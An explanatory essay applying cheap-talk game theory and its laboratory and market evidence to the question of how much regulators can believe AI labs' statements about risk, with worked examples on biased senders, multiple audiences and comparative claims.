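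The ranges also have to fit between 0 and 1. If there are *N* of them and the shortest has length *L*, their lengths are *L*, *L* + 4*b*, *L* + 8*b* and so on, which add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This sum must equal 1, and *L* must be more than zero, so *N* ranges are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the lab can use at most three. The shortest has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the other two have lengths of about 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the cuts at about 0.13 and 0.47. The table shows the finest division possible at several levels of bias.

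| Bias *b* | Most ranges possible | Cuts | Regulator's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The last column uses the standard result that, for a uniform distribution, guessing the midpoint of a range of length *L* gives an average squared error of *L*²/12. A regulator that learns nothing has to guess over the whole scale, which has length 1, so its error is 1/12, or 0.083. At *b* = 0.1, *t* falls in the short range 30 percent of the time and in the long one 70 percent of the time, so the error is (0.3 × 0.3² + 0.7 × 0.7²)/12, or 0.031. This is a reduction of more than 60 percent, even though the source is biased and chooses between only two messages.

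Precision falls quickly as the bias grows. Ten ranges would require a bias below 1/180, or about half a percent of the scale. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest possible number of ranges as −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up to a whole number. At *b* = 0.25 this is 1, so the regulator can do no better than ignore the lab.

The lab also benefits from being understood. Its expected loss is always the regulator's error plus *b*², because the regulator's restriction is right on average and the lab can't shift that average by talking. At *b* = 0.1, the lab's loss falls from 0.093 when the regulator ignores it to 0.041 when the regulator believes "low" and "high". If the regulator knew *t* exactly, the lab would lose only 0.01. It loses the other 0.031 because the regulator knows it is tempted to exaggerate.

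### Warnings and reassurances

The ranges get longer in the direction of the bias, so a lab that people expect to exaggerate is vague when it warns and precise when it reassures. The pattern is reversed for a lab that people expect to play danger down (negative *b*).

| Lab's bias | What "the danger is low" conveys | What "the danger is high" conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates (*b* = +0.1) | *t* is between 0 and 0.3; regulator sets 0.15 | *t* is between 0.3 and 1; regulator sets 0.65 |
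| Plays danger down (*b* = −0.1) | *t* is between 0 and 0.7; regulator sets 0.35 | *t* is between 0.7 and 1; regulator sets 0.85 |

Without any information, the regulator would set a restriction of 0.5. A warning from the exaggerating lab raises that by 0.15, to 0.65, while a reassurance lowers it by 0.35, to 0.15. The warning has less effect because the lab gives it in 70 percent of cases, including many where the danger is moderate. It gives a reassurance only when the danger is so small that even a lab wanting stricter rules would find a restriction of 0.65 excessive.

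In the public dispute of 2026, David Sacks claimed that the labs raise alarms to get rules that suit them. By this reasoning, if he is right, their warnings deserve little weight, but he should believe a lab that calls one of its systems safe. People who compare the labs with cigarette companies should instead discount the reassurances and treat an admission of serious danger as close to exact. A critic who dismisses both kinds of statement needs a further argument, for example that the bias is so large that the labs' statements convey no information.

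A lab's bias depends on the audience and the rule under discussion, so the same statement can convey more precise information in one debate than in another. Suppose a lab says that its newest model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the regulator is considering limits on that lab's own training runs, it would expect the lab to play down the danger, so the admission is strong evidence. If the regulator is considering expensive tests for every developer, the lab may gain from alarm, so the statement is weaker evidence. Both readings apply the general model to labs, and they are only as reliable as the guess about what the lab wants.

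A lab's interest in staying alive lets it make more precise statements and still be believed. In the earlier example, when the lab comes to care twice as much about getting the rule right, its bias shrinks from −0.1 to −0.05, and the number of risk ranges it can credibly distinguish rises from two to three. A lab with real and intense fear can therefore be believed when it says whether the danger is low, medium or high, but it is still far from being believed to the nearest percentage point.

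### What "10 percent" can mean

People at the labs often state their warnings as probabilities, such as Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" and Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent. In the model, *t* is a restriction, so a listener has to convert the probability into a restriction before the model applies.

A regulator might consider every probability of extinction from 0 to 20 percent equally likely, and impose no restriction at 0, a ban at 20 percent, and something proportionate in between. A bias of 0.1 then means the lab wants the regulator to act as if the probability were two percentage points higher than it is. That disagreement is small by the standards of this debate, but it leaves only two believable statements, "below 6 percent" and "above 6 percent". If the lab says "10 percent", the regulator can conclude only that the lab's real estimate is between 6 and 20 percent, and should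 act on the average, 13 percent.

If the bias were ten times smaller, at a fifth of a percentage point, seven ranges would be possible and "10 percent" would mean roughly 6.6 to 10.3 percent. These numbers are invented, but the following result doesn't depend on them. A speaker with any known bias on this scale can't get listeners to take an exact figure as exact, because if they did, the speaker would want to give a slightly different one.

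Hubinger may still believe exactly what he says, but a listener who knows only his words and his interests can't distinguish him from a colleague who believes 7 percent and rounds up for effect.

Stating a range, as Amodei does, does not solve the problem either. His 10 to 25 percent describes how unsure he is, and a biased speaker can inflate both ends of a range as easily as a single number. The ranges in the model describe how far a listener can trust a speaker who knows the risk exactly. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is closer in form to the believable statement "above 6 percent". But the listener still has to infer the actual cutoff from Hubinger's incentives, because in the model words mean whatever speakers use them to mean, and "10 percent" can name the upper range just as "high" can.

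A listener therefore has a practical reason to ignore small changes in a lab's figures. If a chief executive's estimate rises from 10 to 12 percent between interviews, a listener who can distinguish only two ranges learns nothing from the change. A move from "negligible" to "10 percent" could cross the boundary between those ranges, which would justify a response.

### Many equilibria and one scale

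At *b* = 0.05, the model has equilibria with three ranges, two ranges, and one range (the babbling equilibrium). The definition of equilibrium doesn't select among them, so the table above gives the most a listener could learn and doesn't predict how much listeners will learn.

Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions that the worked example meets, the equilibrium with the most ranges is better for both sides than any other. That would be a good reason to expect this equilibrium, but the result holds only before the lab learns *t*. Afterwards, a lab with moderately bad news may prefer that the regulator ignore all labs' statements. At *b* = 0.1, for example, a lab that finds *t* = 0.4 wants a restriction of 0.5, which is exactly what it would get if the regulator ignored all labs. If the regulator listens, the lab's best choice is to say "high", which leads to a restriction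 of 0.65.

Some theoretical work supports expecting the most informative outcome anyway. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Chen with a few senders who always tell the truth and a few receivers who believe everything. As these senders and receivers become rarer, the only remaining equilibrium of a natural kind approaches the most informative one in the original game. Even a few people like Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job to speak, might have this effect among AI researchers, but they would not make a lab's statements more precise than the table allows.

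The limits in the table apply when the lab sends one message and the regulator receives it perfectly, so a different way of communicating might get around them. Blume and colleagues found that a small chance of garbled messages can make both sides better off at almost every level of bias. They recount an example by the economist Roger Myerson in which a sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation holds. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this doubt softens the receiver's reaction enough that the sender is willing to use the pigeon.

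Conversation can help for a related reason. Blume and colleagues also describe a result by Krishna and Morgan, in which the two sides first hold a meeting whose success depends partly on chance. The sender gives more precise information later only if the meeting succeeds. A sender who dislikes that risk will reveal more at the start, and on average both sides gain. A regulator might therefore learn more from a series of meetings with a lab than from its published essays, even without new evidence. But the sender never reveals everything in equilibrium, in either the noisy game or the original.

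The single scale from 0 to 1 is a bigger simplification. The MIT lecturer defends it by saying that the world may have any number of dimensions and *t* just represents which decision would be best, all things considered. That works when the regulator has one decision to make, but AI regulators have several, including whom to hold liable, which tests to require and how fast to let training proceed. A lab can be biased about one and neutral about another. For example, it may care a lot about how many inspectors arrive but little about whether they look first at hacking or at biological weapons. It could then be vague about the total danger but exact about where to look. A model with a single *b* leaves out this difference, so it understates what some statements can convey.

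### When the listener does not know the bias

The worked example assumes that the regulator knows *b*, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI knows how much its leaders' interests distort what they say. Observers in 2026 disagreed even about whether those interests led the leaders to overstate or understate the risk.

*An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) studies this problem in finance, where investors don't know whether a brokerage analyst wants to inform them honestly or push up a stock's price. Morgan and Stocken found that if investors have any doubt about the analyst's incentives, even an honest analyst can't fully reveal what they know. Their model has equilibria in which analysts use coarse rating categories like those of real brokerages. Under certain conditions, an honest analyst can credibly convey bad news about a stock but never good news.

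An honest analyst who thinks a stock is excellent sounds just like a biased one who thinks it is fairly good. A biased analyst would rarely want to call a stock bad, so that claim is easier to believe. Blume and colleagues add that the honest analyst in this model can reveal exactly how bad the news is if it is bad enough.

The same reasoning should apply to an AI lab, but what it can say precisely depends on what the public suspects. If people think a lab is either honest or exaggerating the danger, an honest lab can believably give an exact estimate when the danger is low, but not when it is high. If they think it is either honest or hiding danger, it can be exact about severe danger, but its reassurances have to be vaguer to be believed.

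Surprisingly, the regulator can make smaller errors when it doesn't know the direction of the bias. Suppose it thinks *b* is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1. There is an equilibrium with two statements in which the exaggerating lab says "high" whenever *t* is above 0.4 and the understating lab says it whenever *t* is above 0.6. The regulator sets 0.26 after "low" and 0.74 after "high". At its cutoff, each lab would prefer 0.5, which is halfway between these values, so it is indifferent between the two statements, as equilibrium requires. The regulator's expected squared error is 0.026, compared with 0.031 if it knew the bias was +0.1.

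A regulator that is unsure of the lab's bias learns more because it reacts more strongly to the word "high", which might have come from a lab that is reluctant to say it. This stronger reaction deters exaggeration. Suppose an exaggerating lab finds *t* = 0.35 and wants a restriction of 0.45. If the regulator knew the lab's bias, the lab would say "high" and get 0.65. If the regulator is unsure, "high" would lead to 0.74, which is too far above what the lab wants, so the lab says "low". The difference is larger when the possible biases are +0.25 and −0.25. A regulator that knew the bias would learn nothing and have an error of 0.083, but one that didn't know it could reduce the error to 0.048.

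This result depends on the two suspicions being evenly balanced. As the regulator becomes surer of one suspicion, the result moves back toward the result for a known bias. Still, the labs' statements can be informative even if nobody can tell whether the labs are exaggerating the risk or hiding it.

### Tests in the laboratory

Economists can't measure a real AI lab's bias, but they can assign a bias to players in an experiment. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) was the first direct test of the theory. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 4 and sent a message about it to the receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 4. The experimenters varied how far apart the two players' preferred choices were. As preferences diverged, messages became less informative and the receiver's choice matched the true number less often.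 The drop in matches was weak between treatments that differed only slightly.

The design made it hard to distinguish a receiver who believed the message from one who ignored it. A receiver who learned nothing should have been indifferent between choosing 2 and 3. Cai and Wang (2003) point out in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* that if she leaned toward whichever number the sender had named, she would look half the time like someone who had learned everything.

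Cai and Wang's own experiment avoided this. Their subjects, mostly UCLA undergraduates, played at computers and never had the same partner twice. In each round, the computer showed the sender a secret number, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The sender then sent a message of the form "The number I received is 7", which could be true or false. The receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. She earned most if her choice matched the secret number, while the sender earned most if it exceeded the secret number by *d*, a gap both players knew. Each player could earn up to 110 points in a round and exchanged the points for money at the end.

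For the four gaps Cai and Wang used, the most informative equilibrium has the same shape as in the worked example. At *d* = 0.5 the sender tells the exact truth. At *d* = 1.2 he distinguishes only {1, 3} from {5, 7, 9}, and at *d* = 2 only {1} from everything else. At *d* = 4 he conveys nothing. The table compares the correlations in that equilibrium with the ones they observed. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

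| Gap *d* | Secret number and message (theory / actual) | Message and choice (theory / actual) | Secret number and choice (theory / actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, every correlation falls as the gap grows. But except at the smallest gap, senders told more truth than in equilibrium and receivers relied on them more. At *d* = 4, where the theory predicts that receivers will ignore the messages, they still followed them to a considerable degree. Receivers' decisions did not improve correspondingly, and at the two middle gaps their choices tracked the secret number less well than equilibrium play would have allowed.

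Receivers lost points by trusting the messages. At *d* = 4 they earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 they could have expected from choosing 5 every time without reading the message. Senders earned 36.9, more than the predicted 29.5. The messages did contain information, but it was useful mostly to someone who knew how to discount them. When a sender at this gap claimed to have received a 5, the secret number averaged 3.25, and in 44 percent of cases it was actually 1.

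Cai and Wang found no clear sign that subjects learned over a session of 31 rounds, even though both players saw the true number, the message and the choice after each round. They classified about three-quarters of their subjects by how many steps ahead they reasoned. Some senders told the truth, and some receivers believed the message. Others went a step further, with senders naming the number they wanted chosen and receivers subtracting the gap. These are the first steps of the unraveling described above, and most people seem to stop after a few.

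Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects. It could come from a preference for honesty or from limited reasoning about other people. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, used an experiment with team decisions to separate the two. They found that most truth-telling in the strategic game was the sender's best response to what he expected the receiver to do. If that carries over to AI labs, a lab's truthful statements need not mean that it values honesty, and it might stop making them if it expected its audience to respond differently.

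Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, play the sender in the same game as the worked example. They used biases from 0 to 0.12 and collected almost 40,000 messages. The models typically reported the true state plus their own bias rather than a range, so with *b* = 0.01, a model given a true state of 0.40 would report 0.41. At *b* = 0.12, the messages carried 82 percent of the available information, compared with 18 percent in the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

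Such exaggeration gains the sender nothing, because a listener who knows the bias can subtract it. No listener did this while the models were sending messages, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages afterwards. The stronger models could play the equilibrium when prompted. When the prompt stated how many ranges the equilibrium had, 20 to 99 percent of their messages named a correct range, depending on the model and the setting.

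None of these senders had much at stake. Average earnings in Cai and Wang's sessions ranged from about $10 to $32, plus a $5 show-up fee. A company preparing an essay for regulators has weeks to draft it and staff whose job is to predict readers' reactions, so its statements may be closer to equilibrium than a student's. The experiments are a better guide to how the audience behaves, because most people read such an essay quickly and only once.

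### Investors who took analysts literally

Stock recommendations allow a test with real money. Analysts have an incentive to rate companies too highly, because good ratings generate trading and keep the companies' managers friendly. The incentive is stronger when the analyst's own bank is selling the company's shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, studied how investors responded to such ratings on the New York Stock Exchange in the 1990s and early 2000s. Fewer than 5 percent of the roughly 121,000 recommendations were "sell" or "strong sell".

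They couldn't see who was trading, so they attributed trades above $50,000 to institutions such as pension funds and trades below $20,000 to individuals. The large traders treated every rating as one step lower than stated. They bought after "strong buy", did nothing unusual after "buy", and sold after "hold". Small traders took the ratings literally, buying after "buy" and doing nothing unusual after "hold".

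Large traders also discounted favorable ratings more heavily when the analyst's bank had a business relationship with the company, but small traders didn't. Ignorance of the relationship could explain this difference. As Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue, though, it can't explain why small traders failed to discount ratings in general, because anyone who follows ratings can notice that almost none are negative.

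Taking the ratings literally was costly. Over one year, a portfolio that followed analysts with a business relationship did 17.8 percent worse than the market, and one that followed the other analysts did 4.5 percent worse. The order of the ratings was still informative, and large traders used it. They had in effect learned what the ratings meant in practice, as the receiver does in the model.

AI labs also speak to a mixed audience. Some readers will adjust a warning for the lab's interests, and others will take "10 percent" literally. The literal readers give the lab a reason to exaggerate, because it can sway them even if it sways nobody else. The model's result that a known exaggerator gains nothing from exaggerating depends on every listener making the adjustment.

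Professional investors could also compare ratings with what later happened to thousands of stocks, and an institution that kept misjudging the ratings would lose clients. Nobody can compare a lab's past estimates of extinction risk with a record of outcomes, so a regulator has to infer from the lab's interests how much to discount its estimates.

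## Can a lab that always wants the same reaction be believed?

With a bias of 0.1, a lab that finds very little danger still wants light rules, so a regulator can believe it when it says "low". Some senders want the same reaction whatever the state *t* is, and economists call their preferences state-independent. A company selling shares, for example, wants the highest price it can get whether its technology is good or bad, and a lab may want its rivals to be as cautious as possible whatever the danger.

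A lab that always wants the same reaction can't change what a single listener does by saying how large a single risk is. It can influence listeners if it speaks to several audiences at once and they give it conflicting incentives, or if it ranks several risks without saying how large any of them is.

### Why one claim to one listener fails

Suppose the regulator sets the restriction at its average estimate of *t*, and the lab always gains from a stricter rule. Kevin Smith, in slides for a Stanford lecture on cheap talk, gives a short proof that the lab's words make no difference. If labs used two messages, one leading to a restriction of 0.3 and the other to 0.7, every lab would prefer to send the second, whatever it had found. No lab would then send the first, which contradicts the assumption that labs use both. So every message in use must lead to the same restriction. The regulator's estimates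 must also average out to its original one, so that restriction is 0.5, the same as it would have set without hearing anything.

The proof applies equally to a lab that always wants a looser rule and to one that wants the strictest rules because it sincerely believes in them.

The lab can still reveal information that doesn't affect the restriction. In an example of Smith's, the sender says "tea" when the state is near either end of the scale and "coffee" when it is in the middle. If "tea" means below 0.25 or above 0.75, the regulator's average estimate of the danger is 0.5 after either word, so it sets the restriction at 0.5 and the lab has no reason to lie. The regulator still learns whether the danger is near an end of the scale or in the middle. But if it responded to "tea" with extra inspections, a lab that disliked inspections would always say "coffee".

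### Two audiences at once

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the sender a second listener. There are two possible states, and each listener chooses between two actions. Each wants the action that fits the state and doesn't care what the other listener does. The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each listener. A listener that is a rival lab might also care what the sender does next, which calls for a different model.

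The model turns on how much the sender gains from honesty, meaning its payoff when a listener believes the truth minus its payoff when that listener believes the opposite. Call these gains *v*₁ and *v*₂ with one listener, in states 1 and 2, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ with the other. In private, the sender can be honest with a listener only if neither of the two gains with that listener is negative. In public, the same claim reaches both listeners, so an honest equilibrium exists if

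*v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0.

In a hypothetical example, an AI lab knows whether a new kind of model is dangerous. Either way, it wants a rival to think the model is dangerous and slow down, and the regulator to think the model is safe and leave it alone.

| Lab's gain from honesty | Model is dangerous | Model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| With the rival | +3 | −2 |
| With the regulator | −1 | +4 |
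| **With both, in public** | **+2** | **+2** |
| With investors who reward "danger" | +3 | −3 |
| **With all three, in public** | **+5** | **−1** |

Neither listener can trust the lab in private. A lab with a safe model would gain 2 by telling the rival alone that the model is dangerous, and a lab with a dangerous model would gain 1 by telling the regulator alone that it is safe. In public, both listeners hear the same claim. If the lab calls a safe model dangerous, it still gains 2 from the rival but loses 4 with the regulator. If it calls a dangerous model safe, it gains 1 from the regulator but loses 3 with the rival. The lab therefore does best by telling the truth whether its model is safe or dangerous, so both listeners can believe its public statements.

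Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their examples include a politician who wants votes from both liberals and conservatives, and a firm that wants to look rich to the agency rating its bonds and poor to its union.

Opposite temptations are not enough to keep a lab honest. Suppose the rival's caution were worth 3 to the lab and the regulator's leniency were worth 4, whether or not the model is dangerous. The lab's net gain from telling the truth would be −1 when the model is dangerous and +1 when it is safe, so it would always say "safe". Mutual discipline requires the rival's caution to matter at least as much as the regulator's leniency when the model is dangerous, and no more than the regulator's leniency when the model is safe. That is plausible for AI. A lab with a dangerous model might hold it back anyway, so it would lose little from strict rules and have good reason to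 fear a rival's version. A lab with a safe model would lose sales under every rule. But nobody has measured these stakes, and listeners need to know at least whether the lab gains or loses by telling the truth in each case before they can rely on what it says.

### When another listener spoils the conversation

The last two rows of the table add investors, who pay 3 more for the shares of a lab that says "danger", perhaps because they think a dangerous model must be powerful. In the safe state the sum falls from +2 to −1. The lab now gains by calling a safe model dangerous, so no one learns anything from hearing it say "danger". If investors paid only 2 more, the lab would still be honest.

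Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, where one listener could believe the sender in private but not in public, because a second listener gives the sender strong reasons to lie. They suggest that people may write less honest letters of recommendation if the subject will read them, and that heads of state negotiating in public might produce only posturing. In what they call one-sided discipline, the sender's reasons for honesty with one listener outweigh its reasons to lie to the other. If honesty gains the sender 25 with the first listener and loses it 15 with the second in each state, both can believe a public statement, but they can't if the gain is only 10. If each listener could trust the sender in private, both can also trust it in public, because two gains that are not negative can't add up to a loss.

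Publicity therefore doesn't always make a lab more credible. In the example, the regulator should trust a public statement over a private briefing as long as investors are indifferent. Once investors reward alarm, the regulator should prefer a closed meeting that the rival also attends, where the sums are +2 and +2 again. This works only if investors don't hear what the lab says there.

A lab that could speak credibly may still prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. The boss wants both to stay and keeps quiet because both may stay if each still hopes to be promoted. The same can happen with the lab if we leave out investors and assume its payoff from a listener is zero when that listener acts on the wrong belief. Honesty then gives the lab a payoff of 2 whether the model is dangerous or safe. Suppose that, if the lab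 is silent, the rival slows down just in case and the regulator waits for proof before acting. Silence would give the lab 3 if the model is dangerous and 4 if it is safe, because the lab gets what it wants from both listeners.

If the rival races ahead when in doubt, the lab has a better reason to speak. That assumption is closer to how researchers such as Jacob Coxon describe the industry. Silence would then give the lab a payoff of 0 in the dangerous state and 2 in the safe one. Farrell and Gibbons expect the sender to tell the truth in cases like this. The lab's claim that its model is dangerous is then self-signaling, which listeners can check against what they know of the lab's interests.

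### Averages on a finer scale

A model with only two states allows a sender only full honesty or none. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, put two listeners into Crawford and Sobel's model, where the state can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. They found that a sender speaking in public should behave as if it faced one listener whose interests lie between those of the real two. With the usual squared losses, and if both listeners matter equally to the sender, its bias relative to this imaginary listener is the average of its biases relative to the real ones.

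In one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, a sender has a bias of 0 toward one listener and ½ toward the other. It can tell the first listener everything in private, but in public its average bias is ¼, which is too large for it to tell either listener anything. In another example, the sender's biases are −½ and +½. It can tell neither listener anything in private, but it can tell both the exact truth in public because the biases average to 0.

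Suppose a rival's caution and a regulator's strictness both depend on the same danger. An AI lab wants the rival to be 0.35 more cautious, and the regulator 0.25 less strict, than each would choose to be. Either bias alone is too large for the lab to convey anything. But the two partly cancel, leaving an average bias of 0.05, so a public statement can distinguish three ranges of danger.

Goltsman and Pavlov also found that a sender can often convey more by making a public announcement and then giving each listener details in private than by using either method alone. A lab might announce the general level of danger to everyone and then brief the regulator, as long as the regulator takes the lab's bias toward regulators into account.

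### Selling shares while competitors listen

In those models the sender's gains are assumed. In a 1994 model by Gigler, which Smith sets out in detail, they come from an ordinary business problem. A firm knows how strong demand for its product is. It must sell shares to raise money, so it wants investors to think demand is high. But it also has a competitor that will produce more if demand seems high, so the firm wants the competitor to think demand is low. If the firm speaks to either of them privately, it can't tell them anything useful.

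A simplified version with two levels of demand shows why a public statement can work. The product's price equals the demand level, 6 or 9, minus the total output of two firms, and there are no costs. One firm needs to raise 2 by selling shares, and investors value it at its expected profit. If everyone believes demand is 6, the competitor makes 2 units, investors expect a profit of 4, and the firm must sell half of its shares. If everyone believes demand is 9, the competitor makes 3 units, investors expect a profit of 9, and the firm sells only 22 percent. The table shows what the original owners end up with.

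| Actual demand | Firm says "6" | Firm says "9" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% of 4.00 = **2.00** | 78% of 2.25 = 1.75 |
| 9 | 50% of 12.25 = 6.13 | 78% of 9.00 = **7.00** |

The owners do best by telling the truth in both rows. With strong demand, understating it would raise profit from 9 to 12.25, because the competitor would hold back, but the owners would have to give up too much of the company. With weak demand, overstating it would let the owners give up fewer shares but would bring in a competitor that takes most of the profit.

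The firm is honest about demand only if the amount of money it needs is between about 1.6 and 2.3. If it needs only 1, it sells few shares anyway, and a firm with strong demand would pretend demand is weak. If it needs 3, a firm with weak demand would pretend demand is strong. When demand can take any value in a range, Gigler found that the firm can never reveal it exactly and can at best say which part of the range it falls in.

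A lab that tells investors how powerful its systems are is in a similar position, because competitors read the same documents and may spend more to catch up. By this reasoning, its claims about power are least credible when it needs a lot of outside money relative to the value of its business. The model doesn't directly cover claims of danger. But to the extent that investors take warnings of danger as evidence of power, a warning issued just before a share sale deserves more suspicion than the same warning from a lab that isn't raising money.

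### What happened when students played the game

Battaglini and Makarov ran the first laboratory test of Farrell and Gibbons's predictions, with 48 Princeton students, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010). In each round one player, the sender, saw the result of a coin toss and reported "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. Each listener then chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which the sender had to give both listeners the same report. Each three-player game combined two of the earlier two-player games, so Battaglini and Makarov could see what changed when they added a second listener.

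In the mutual discipline game, an honest sender lost 10 points with one listener and gained 20 with the other, and the coin flip decided which listener was which. The games for one-sided discipline and subversion used the gains and losses of 25, 15 and 10 given earlier. A sender whose reports carried no information would be truthful half the time.

| Game | True reports in private, to each listener | True reports in public | Prediction for public reports |
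|---|---|---|---|
| Both listeners can trust the sender alone | 97% and 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% | 50% |
| Neither can trust the sender, alone or in public | 72% and 63% | 56% | 50% |

The most striking result is for mutual discipline, the least intuitive prediction. Senders misled each listener about half the time in private but told the truth 94 percent of the time when both were listening. Subversion was weaker than predicted, because senders still told the truth in 80 percent of rounds. In all ten comparisons between a private game and its public version, senders changed their behavior, or kept it the same, as the theory predicted.

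Listeners did so in eight of the ten. The clearest failure came in one-sided discipline, among the listeners who had a conflict with the sender. The other listener's presence kept the sender honest, and 92 percent of the reports were true, but these listeners acted on the report only 17 percent of the time. They would have done better by choosing at random. Battaglini and Makarov think these listeners considered their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other listener. Such mistakes became rarer with practice, and fell fastest in the games that listeners found hardest.

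People who hear an AI lab's warning may make the same mistake. Someone who notices only that the lab wants lighter regulation, or only that it wants a higher share price, will judge the statement as if nobody else were listening. The students had help that the public lacks, since they could see everyone's payoffs on the screen and learned after each round whether the sender had told the truth.

### Saying which risk is larger

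A lab that always wants the same reaction can still be believed, even by a single listener, if it knows about more than one risk. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) studied an expert who wants the same reaction whatever the truth but has information about several things. They proved that such an expert can always make some comparison that listeners can believe and that changes their estimates, provided the listeners know what the expert wants.

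Suppose a regulator worries about two risks from a new model, hacking and biological weapons. It measures each from 0 to 1 and considers every combination equally likely, so it begins with an estimate of ½ for each. The lab wants the total of the two estimates to be as low as possible. For the reason already given, the lab can't credibly say anything about the total, but it can credibly say which risk is larger.

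The larger of two such random numbers is ⅔ on average and the smaller is ⅓. If the lab says hacking is the larger risk and the regulator believes it, the regulator's estimates become ⅔ for hacking and ⅓ for biological weapons. The opposite claim reverses them. The two estimates add up to 1 either way, so the lab gains nothing by lying. The regulator does gain, because its expected squared error, added over the two risks, falls from 0.167 to 0.111.

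In this example the lab can also report the exact gap. If it says that the risk from hacking exceeds the risk from biological weapons by 0.4, the regulator's estimates become 0.7 and 0.3, which still add up to 1. The regulator's error falls to 0.083, half of what it was. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that when an expert's payoff is a weighted sum of the estimates, the expert can reveal almost everything, leaving out only one dimension of the information. If a lab cares about the total of ten risks, the dimension it can't reveal is that total.

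### Comparisons from a lab that minds one risk more

A plain ranking fails if the lab cares more about one of the estimates, because it would always name the other risk as the larger. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's solution is for listeners to adjust how they interpret the comparison. They describe a news network that gains four times as much from exaggerating one political scandal as from exaggerating another. Viewers should raise their estimate of a scandal only slightly if the network plays up the first one, and by much more if it plays up the second.

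The same weights can represent Kayser-Bril's charge that the labs' talk of extinction distracts politicians from present harm. Suppose a lab loses four times as much from alarm about present harm as from alarm about extinction, and the regulator knows this. Applying Chakraborty and Harbaugh's method to two risks that are again equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 gives these estimates:

| What the lab says | Estimate of present harm | Estimate of extinction risk |
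|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Extinction is the bigger problem" | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| "Present harm is the bigger problem" | 0.56 | 0.26 |

With present harm counted four times, every row adds up to 2.5, so the lab has no reason to lie. Talk of extinction raises the regulator's estimate of extinction risk but hardly lowers the estimate of present harm, so it mostly fails as a distraction. It can succeed only with listeners who don't know about the lab's motive or don't allow for it. Kayser-Bril's account of European politicians suggests that such listeners exist.

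Which comparison a lab can credibly make depends on what it wants. A lab that wants its own model to look safe and a rival's to look dangerous, and cares equally about both goals, would always claim to be the safer of the two, so listeners learn nothing from that claim. But it can credibly say that both models are more dangerous than people think, or that both are less so. Those statements move both estimates of danger to ⅔ or both to ⅓. The gap between the estimates stays at zero, so the lab gains nothing by lying. A lab that competes on its reputation for safety is therefore more believable about the industry's overall risk than about how it compares with its rivals.

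The lab may still dislike making a comparison that listeners would believe. If a regulator will block a model when any single risk looks serious, the lab cares about the highest estimate. That estimate is ½ if the lab stays silent and ⅔ after any ranking, so the lab would prefer that listeners ignore what it says. A salesperson with two products benefits from a higher top estimate, because the buyer needs to like only one of them. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, saying which product is better raises the chance of a sale from ½ to ⅔ and also helps the buyer.

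### Making good news less convincing

All the escapes described so far require a sender who wants the same reaction in every state to be exactly indifferent among the messages it uses. Otherwise, it would send only the ones that served it best. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) worked out what such a sender can achieve in general and found that it gains credibility by weakening the messages that favor it.

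Their example is a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and the lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75 percent sure that it is good. The think tank gets 0 if nothing passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 2 if reform 2 passes. A lab would be in the same position if it wanted some new law and preferred mandatory testing to legal liability.

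The think tank would always recommend reform 2 if the lawmaker simply believed it. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also one time in three when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right exactly 75 percent of the time, which leaves the lawmaker undecided. The lawmaker passes reform 2 half the time, so the think tank gets 1 on average. A recommendation of reform 1 is always right, so the lawmaker always follows it, and the think tank again gets 1. The think tank has no reason to prefer either message, and it does better than the 0 it would get by saying nothing.

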